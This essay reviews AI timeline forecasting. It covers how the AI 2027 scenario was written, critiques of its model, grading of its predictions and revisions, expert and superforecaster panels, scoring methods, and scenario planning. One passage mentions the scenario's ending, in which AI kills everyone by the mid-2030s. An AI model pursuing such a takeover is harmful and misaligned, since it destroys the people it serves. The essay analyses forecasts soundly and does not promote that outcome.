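Just over half of the 2021 essay's predictions were entirely correct. The share fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as one would expect when each prediction builds on the last. One person graded the predictions and did not compare them with what other informed people expected in 2021. There is also a selection effect, because people went back to this essay after it had turned out well and forgot most of the others from that year. AI 2027 is a fairer test of the method because it became famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be.

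### How the group wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo and four co-authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. Co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on RAND's forecasting leaderboard. Scott Alexander, another co-author, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The reasoning behind the numbers is in research supplements.

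In the scenario, the leading company is a fictional one called OpenBrain. It trains a model called Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 200 times the compute used for GPT-4, and uses it to speed up its own research. During 2027, AI takes over the company's coding and then the rest of its research, while China steals the leading model and races to keep up. In the group's first ending, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s. The group added a second ending, in which people slow down in time, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

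AI 2027 forecasts the path to automated coding mostly by extrapolating measured trends in computation, test scores, revenue and the length of tasks AI can do. It forecasts the path from there to superintelligence with a deductive model. Nobody has measured how fast a company improves its AI once AI does all the research, so the group had to derive that speed from premises about the research feedback loop. It also had to derive the AI's goals from premises about training. The two parts overlap a little, because some speed-up from AI already affects the dates in the first part, but nearly everything graded so far belongs to the extrapolated part.

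### The model behind the date

One supplement contains a computer model that forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, roughly an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of the model's two methods starts with METR's 80% time horizon, set at 15 minutes, and extends that horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. In about 40% of the simulations, each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of time. In about another 40%, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

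A computational physicist who went through the code in mid-2025 objected most strongly to the second curve. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65), so infinitely many fit into 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028 wherever it starts. In a simplified calculation, the starting horizon therefore has little effect on the date. The horizon reaches ten working years, Lifland's requirement, after about 37 months if it starts at 15 minutes, and after about 45 months if it starts at 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. When someone ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the runs that use other curves do depend on the starting point.

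The physicist also pointed out that the simulation never varied the 10%, even though it was among the most influential numbers in the model. The group had justified it by suggesting that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long ones. The physicist doubted this because an amateur can do many week-long jobs by following tutorials, but a year-long job usually takes experience. The physicist also noted that AI systems have far fewer examples of long jobs to learn from.

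Lifland checked the critique for factual errors, accepted several points and changed the model so that the 10% could vary, though he still disagreed about the method. The group's main defence is that horizons must eventually become infinite, which doesn't support any particular rate.

The group also had to correct a widely shared graph whose curve the model had not produced. The mistake greatly affects how accurate the forecast looks now. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that METR's 80% horizon has grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the actual model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph.

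These faults would matter more if the story's dates had come from the model. The authors had almost finished the text before METR published its trend, so they based the dates mainly on their own judgment. The model therefore provides little independent evidence for the 2027 timeline.

### Marcus and the "postponed" apocalypse

Marcus makes a more general objection in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He accepts that AI 2027 is conceivable but thinks events are very unlikely to go exactly as described, and he calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science".

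Kokotajlo agrees that a full story is much less likely to come true than a few specific claims. He writes stories anyway because gaps in the plot can show that a future is less plausible than it seemed, and because writing them raises questions he wouldn't otherwise have asked. Marcus's objection counts against the whole story but, as with Hanson's book, not against each part. The important claims need their own probabilities, which the story doesn't give, and a reader absorbed in the plot may not notice that they're missing.

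Marcus declared the scenario postponed in November 2025, after Kokotajlo said his forecasts were now longer. Two months later, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 ran a story based on a Guardian report under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). Kokotajlo replied that the group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario.

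The confusion is between the mode, which is the most likely single year, and the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 40% later. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029. Forecasts of new technology often have a median later than the mode, because a project can be decades late but only a little early.

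Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the group began writing. By publication it had moved to 2028, but he still considered 2027 the single most likely year, so the group kept that date. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, with about four in five possible futures being slower. The title and exact dates made this easy to miss, and the group added a note about it to the scenario's website that November.

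Writing a scenario one likely step at a time can also make its events happen too fast. Suppose a company has to complete ten stages, each with a 30% chance of running three months late. A writer who picks the most likely outcome at every stage will describe a project with no delays, which has only about a 3% chance of happening. The most likely total delay is nine months.

### Grading the story

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Five months of predicted progress had therefore taken six, which is about 83% of the predicted pace. These were the easiest predictions, though, and parts of the scenario's account of 2025 were already true when the scenario was published.

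Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the whole of 2025 in February 2026. They expressed each result as a pace multiplier. If a quantity reaches some level after eight months in the story but takes ten months in reality, the multiplier is 0.8. Overall, they found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. These are some of the individual results:

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
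|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench score had started at 72%, so it rose by only about a fifth as much as predicted. Respondents to a forecasting survey also overestimated the score, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, while AI 2027 slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue.

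The most important shortfall was in how much AI speeds up AI research, because the rest of the scenario depends on it. The blog Second Thoughts points out that, by the group's own estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Part of the shortfall comes from the group lowering its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The blog also argues that the 65% figure mostly reflects test scores and data centre construction, which are not directly related to what AI can do in practice. A member of the group replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

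The 65% also depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions are about computing power, which the group considers less informative than direct measures of ability, so *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* averages the predictions by category, which gives 58% to 66%. Without the categories, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The group's reason is sensible, but other choices would also have been reasonable.

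By July 2026 the group's preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. The update dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, so the increase since February doesn't show that progress had sped up.

As in 2021, the group did better on technology than on politics. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The next section, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate, because there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. The predicted gap of six months between Chinese and American models was about right, since the actual gap was four. The biggest numerical error was on how prominent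 AI is in the public's mind, which hadn't changed in the survey the group had chosen. The group suspects that it picked a poor measure.

### What a pace multiplier can test

The group uses the multiplier to move the story's dates. In the story, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, this would take about 32 months, until December 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. At 90%, AI would take over coding in March 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. With that change, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

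This method assumes that if the first part of the story runs at 75% of the predicted pace, the second part will too. But the second part depends on the research feedback loop. If the loop is too weak to sustain itself, real progress could stay at 75% of the predicted pace through 2026, then fall further behind each month as the story's progress accelerates. A forecast with the same predictions for 2026 but no intelligence explosion would have the same grade so far. The story's claims about AI systems' goals aren't numerical, so they don't affect the multiplier.

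The grading supports the part of the scenario that extrapolated trends. For more than a year, its forecasts of revenue, computing power and AI coding were useful, though they predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. A forecaster who had expected progress to stall in 2025 would have done much worse.

### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

In December 2025 the group replaced its timelines model with the AI Futures Model. It forecasts three stages:

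1. AI improves until it is an automated coder, meaning that a leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding.
2. AI gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers. In some simulations it goes from there to superintelligence within months, but in others progress fizzles out until the company gets more computing power.

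The new model dated full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from the group's decision that it had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before taking over coding, and less of it came from new evidence. The medians for an automated coder then moved earlier:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
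| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave METR's new measurements as one reason for the April change. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

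By August the group thought that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. It added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI.

A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, so the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, and at five months each, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. His overall forecast was earlier because the full model includes AI speeding up its own development.

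The date depends heavily on current uplift, which is hard to measure. If we keep Kokotajlo's other numbers but use an uplift of 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a study of programmers, the date becomes May 2029. If we use 4, the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, it becomes September 2027. METR thought its figures were too low, and Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

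Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced such choices.

### The return to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. They all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. AI 2027 doesn't reach that level until about five months later, so this measure was now ahead of the scenario. A closely related measure had been the furthest behind in February.

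They estimated the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Use only the AI Futures Model simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The earliest date, February, is the least reliable. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The February date therefore comes from unusual simulations in a model that had just made a bad prediction. When the group also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. The group tried to find out why the model had been wrong but reached no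 strong conclusions, and warned that its quickly written post might contain errors.

All four methods also rely heavily on information from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If the overall factor were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 instead of 1.7. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

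Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group was right to move its dates earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam argues that the forecasts are getting further from reality, since he found that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown slowly and is falling further behind AI 2027.

### Learning or instability

Frequent revisions are not a fault in themselves, because a forecaster should change her mind when she learns something important. But if she can predict which way her next revision will go, she should revise now. The group's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so they have not drifted steadily in one direction. The group also publishes its old forecasts and its reasons for changing them, and it reported the embarrassing 4% itself.

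Mowshowitz argues that much of the November revision came too late, because AI companies had been describing this speed-up for months and the group shouldn't have needed METR to confirm it. But companies' reports about themselves are weak evidence, so it was reasonable to give an outside investigation more weight.

The size of the changes is more worrying. In August Lifland gave only a 10% chance of an automated coder before June 2027, and his median was January 2030. Three months later, his median for a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced system, was in 2027. Either his August range was too narrow or he overreacted in November. The three-to-five-year change in December 2025 is also worrying because it came mostly from rebuilding the model, and a range produced by varying a model's inputs doesn't account for errors in the model itself. Lifland had tried to correct for this by making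 his own forecasts later than the model's.

The November forecast will be easier to score than most because 2027 is close. But since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without intervention to slow it down. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, people may disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or companies had slowed down enough to explain the delay. The group could prevent much of that disagreement by stating now what would count as a substantial slowdown.

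## Expert panels and superforecasters, scored on early questions

The AI Futures Project's dates depend on the judgement of a few people who work closely together. A panel collects forecasts from hundreds of people, so one person's habits matter less. Researchers can also score the same people on events a year or two away. If skill on these early questions carries over to later ones, the scores would help readers judge whose AGI date to believe.

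### Turning an opinion into a score

Experts on a panel give a probability for an event that will either happen or not, and percentiles for a quantity. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answer was 18%. Experts also gave a 25th percentile, the figure they thought the true share had a 25% chance of falling below, and the median answer was 9%.

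The usual score for a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it rains, and (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49, if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Under this rule, exaggerating gives a forecaster a worse (higher) expected score. If she believes the probability is 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 100% to sound confident, it is 0.30.

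Superforecasters are people with excellent scores of this kind. Most of them finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency in the early 2010s. They stayed accurate over several years, so luck alone is unlikely to explain their scores. Most of their questions were about geopolitics and resolved soon after they were asked.

### From 300 days to 25 years

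Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but an AGI forecast for 2050 has a horizon of almost 9,000 days.

Evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts is scarce because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. Philip Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, some of them looking 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster the further ahead the forecasts looked on topics where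 specialists had no advantage. Forecasting skill can therefore last for decades in some subjects, but borders and nuclear arsenals rarely change, which makes them easier to forecast than a fast-moving technology.

Early AI forecasts have a poor record. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in the analysis of 95 AI predictions that Sarma and colleagues cite, found that over a third of the forecasters had predicted human-level AI 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) suggests that most early forecasts failed because their target was too vague. It contrasts them with a forecast in a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997.

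Surveys of AI researchers have had mixed results. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back about six years later and found that the forecasts had been about right overall. Forecasts of full human-level AI are much less stable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between two surveys only a year apart, and that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. An apparent change in opinion can therefore be no larger than the effect of rewording the question.

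### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether debate could settle disagreements about the long run. Over four months in 2022, 169 people forecast threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants first worked alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another mixed team.

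The two groups still disagreed at the end. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that then occurred:

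| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold, for a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, close to the worst possible. The experts gave 8.6% and scored 0.84. If AI had failed to reach gold, the two scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, and the superforecasters would have scored slightly better. One surprise can't show that 2.3% was a bad forecast, because about one in 43 events with that probability should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor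 forecasting.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

The specialists in both AI and climate expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This improved the specialists' scores on the AI questions but worsened them on the climate questions. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

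Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but no better than the trend. The choice of questions somewhat favoured the simple rules, since many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, the result supports trend extrapolation over the unaided judgement of any one expert.

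### How panels did on 2025 and 2026

The survey that asked people to predict SWE-bench scores and AI companies' revenue for 2025 had 421 respondents, mostly early-career people who expected human-level AI soon. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score that year was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on computer use (60%, against an actual 72.6%) and on a cybersecurity test (62%, against 82%). They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

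The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in mid-2025 with a more eminent group. The panel has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer new questions every month. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

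Benjamin Todd (2026), a panel member, compares the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did a little better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

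| Question | Median expert's forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a coding test | 14% in 2026 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| US working hours assisted by generative AI | 18% in 2030 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
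| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet verified |

The forecasts in the first two rows were clearly wrong. Experts expected AI to take more than five years to reach a FrontierMath score that it passed in little more than one. The other rows need more careful interpretation.

Todd writes that most people expected a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI had reached it in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) dates METR's measurement to 8 May. The measured horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes exceeded the public's median forecast of three hours but was just short of the experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5. Naam cites four hours for the same model, which would exceed all three forecasts. Either way, AI took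 only weeks to make most of the progress the panel had expected by December.

For the coding test, Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commenting on the institute's post points out that the relevant set has only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 53% would mean eight. Both scores are far above the forecast, but each problem is worth almost seven points, so the size of the forecast's error is uncertain.

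Todd also counts AI's share of working time as an underestimate, because most people expected 4% by the end of 2025 and the figure was 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues explain that the panel had seen a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a study whose estimate for November 2024 was later revised to about 4.1%. So the forecasters expected AI's share to double. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, the share grew by only about 40%, and the forecasters overestimated its growth.

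### Mathematics, and the claims of company leaders

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated the solution, and Todd warns that validation could take several years.

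He adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. OpenAI has published computer-checkable proofs for many of these results but says the others could contain errors. If the Navier–Stokes proof fails, the LEAP experts' forecast of 60% by 2040 will look much more reasonable than it does now. The researchers' date of 2054 would still look late, given how much else AI has done in mathematics.

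Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders is the hardest to check, since they rarely gave probabilities. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. *Introducing LEAP* lists some of their dated statements. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, which didn't happen. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Allowing up to three times as long for that prediction too would extend the range to about 2034, and it would be hard for the leaders to be wrong with ranges that wide.

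Amodei also suggested in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The deadline is still far off, but Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI has had no large effect on employment or GDP so far. In his two clear misses on the panel, Todd expected slower change than occurred. His revenue forecast may prove too high, but he correctly predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal.

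### Does early accuracy show whom to trust?

The most direct evidence suggests that early scores do little to show whose long-run views are right. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between tournament participants' scores and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. One possible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that two people can agree about AI's test scores next year and still disagree about how much the tests reveal.

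The tournament's scores combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. On the four AI results alone, the experts did much better than the superforecasters. How much better depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, giving the full set of results a probability of about 0.2% under the experts' forecasts and about 0.003% under the superforecasters'. The results would then favour the experts by a factor of about 65.

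But the four results weren't independent, because language models improved at nearly everything at once, and anyone who underestimated that general improvement would have been wrong on all four tests. If the results amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of only two to four. That is still some evidence, but a reader with other reasons to trust the superforecasters could reasonably keep trusting them.

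Scores also depend on the choice of questions. An Open Philanthropy analysis of an AI tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and several measures of research activity. A tournament with more questions about benchmarks and fewer about computing power would therefore have favoured people who expect rapid progress over the sceptics. Todd's 18 months have the same limitation, because AI progress was unusually fast and anyone who habitually forecasts fast progress would have scored well, with or without any insight into the causes.

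Early scores are more useful for judging a long-run forecast when the early event is part of the reasoning behind it. Suppose someone expects AGI after 2060 because she thinks research mathematics will be very hard for AI. The events of 2026 undermine that reason. If she instead expects AGI after 2060 because she thinks robots will remain clumsy, those events hardly affect her forecast. Her score is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to read her explanation to see the difference. They could do this with LEAP, which collects written explanations with its forecasts.

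The panel's long-run views have changed only a little. Among the experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, the average rating on a ten-point scale rose by only 0.2 for experts and 0.4 for superforecasters. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they did, a median date of 2050. If we include the other 20%, AGI becomes more likely than not by roughly 2057. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier conditional date, 2047, and also expected an eight-hour time horizon sooner than the experts did (2028 instead of 2030), so by then they were no longer the more sceptical group on every question.

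### Conditional trees

Researchers can try to choose questions whose early answers will matter. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a group of forecasting specialists what the field should study, and one of the specialists' top priorities was how to check forecasts that have only partly come due.

To build a conditional tree, forecasters start from a long-run forecast and look for the early events that would change it most. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2040. She gives even odds that by 2028 an AI will run a research project for a month without help. If it does, she would raise her forecast to 60%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 20%. She might also give even odds that an AI will reach some exam score next year, but that result would move her forecast only to 42% or 38%.

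To be informative, an event also has to be reasonably likely. If an event would raise her forecast to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening, the likely result is that it doesn't happen and her forecast falls by half a percentage point. To build the tree, she takes each branch in turn and asks which later event would then matter most.

In 2024, 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions for the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their views on human extinction from AI by 2100. On average, the questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

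In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. One group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the other gave 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point, so by their own estimates they will still disagree in 2030, whatever happens by then.

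People may also not revise their forecasts as they said they would. Once the early events have occurred, researchers can check this by comparing each person's new forecast with what they had said it would be.

AI forecasters could greatly reduce the work of finding informative questions. An AI won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and developers can run hindcasts on such systems by withholding all later information, which isn't possible with people. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Good Judgment also points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the resolved questions on a leading test of AI forecasters are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons. The company sells superforecasters' predictions,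 so it has an interest in saying this, but the same limitation applies to human panels.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters an incentive to think carefully about questions that resolve too far in the future to pay them on the outcome. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects that group to reason carefully, her best guess at its answer should be close to her best guess at the truth. In early experiments on questions that did resolve, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes. The persuasion tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions.

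LEAP asked its experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average answer was 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected that a share of votes isn't a probability, and the institute corrected the wording. An expert can answer 23% and still be certain that most of the panel will choose a different scenario.

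Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from reporting their real opinion when they think everyone else is wrong. Suppose that in 2022 someone gave AI a 30% chance of reaching Olympiad gold by July 2025 and correctly guessed that superforecasters would say 2.3%. Scored on the outcome, she would have received 0.49, far better than the superforecasters' 0.95 (lower is better). Scored on how well she matched the superforecasters, she would have done best to write 2.3%.

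## Scenario sets that assign no probabilities

People who have to plan now for advanced AI can't wait for forecasters to agree. Scenario planners describe several different futures, usually without assigning probabilities, and look for plans that would work tolerably well in all of them. AI 2027 is a single dated scenario, so planners would need other scenarios as well.

Herman Kahn developed the approach in the 1950s at RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force. He wanted to plan for a war between nuclear powers, which had no precedent. He wrote out how a crisis might turn into a war and asked what each side could do at every step. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell wrote scenarios for the oil market, including some in which producing countries cut supply and the price rose sharply. When that happened in late 1973, Shell's managers had already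 thought about how to respond.

A typical exercise has four steps. Suppose a town is deciding how many schools it will need in 2040.

1. The planners list the driving forces, such as birth rates, house building and online teaching.
2. They pick the forces that matter most and are hardest to predict, and cross them. Many or few children, crossed with popular or unpopular online teaching, gives four combinations.
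3. They write a short narrative for each combination, explaining how the town got there.
4. They choose warning indicators, such as the number of births each year, that would show early which future is arriving.

The town might then rent some of its classrooms instead of building them all, because that choice would be acceptable in all four futures.

### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The paper applies scenario planning to AI's abilities and contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review for governments. In its four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates.

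The main variables are nine abilities, each scored from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. If progress stalls, the scores in 2030 are the same as in late 2024.

| Ability | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition (checking its own reasoning) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
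| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The narratives describe what the scores would mean in practice. If progress slows, AI is a useful assistant, but people still have to define its tasks clearly and review important decisions. If progress continues, people set the goals and limits, and AI carries out many month-long digital projects by itself. If it accelerates, AI can set and revise broad strategies as people do, though most robots still lag behind human workers.

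Each scenario also has a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after about 1960, and the discovery of antibiotics slowed once researchers had found the easy ones. Computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell at an increasing rate.

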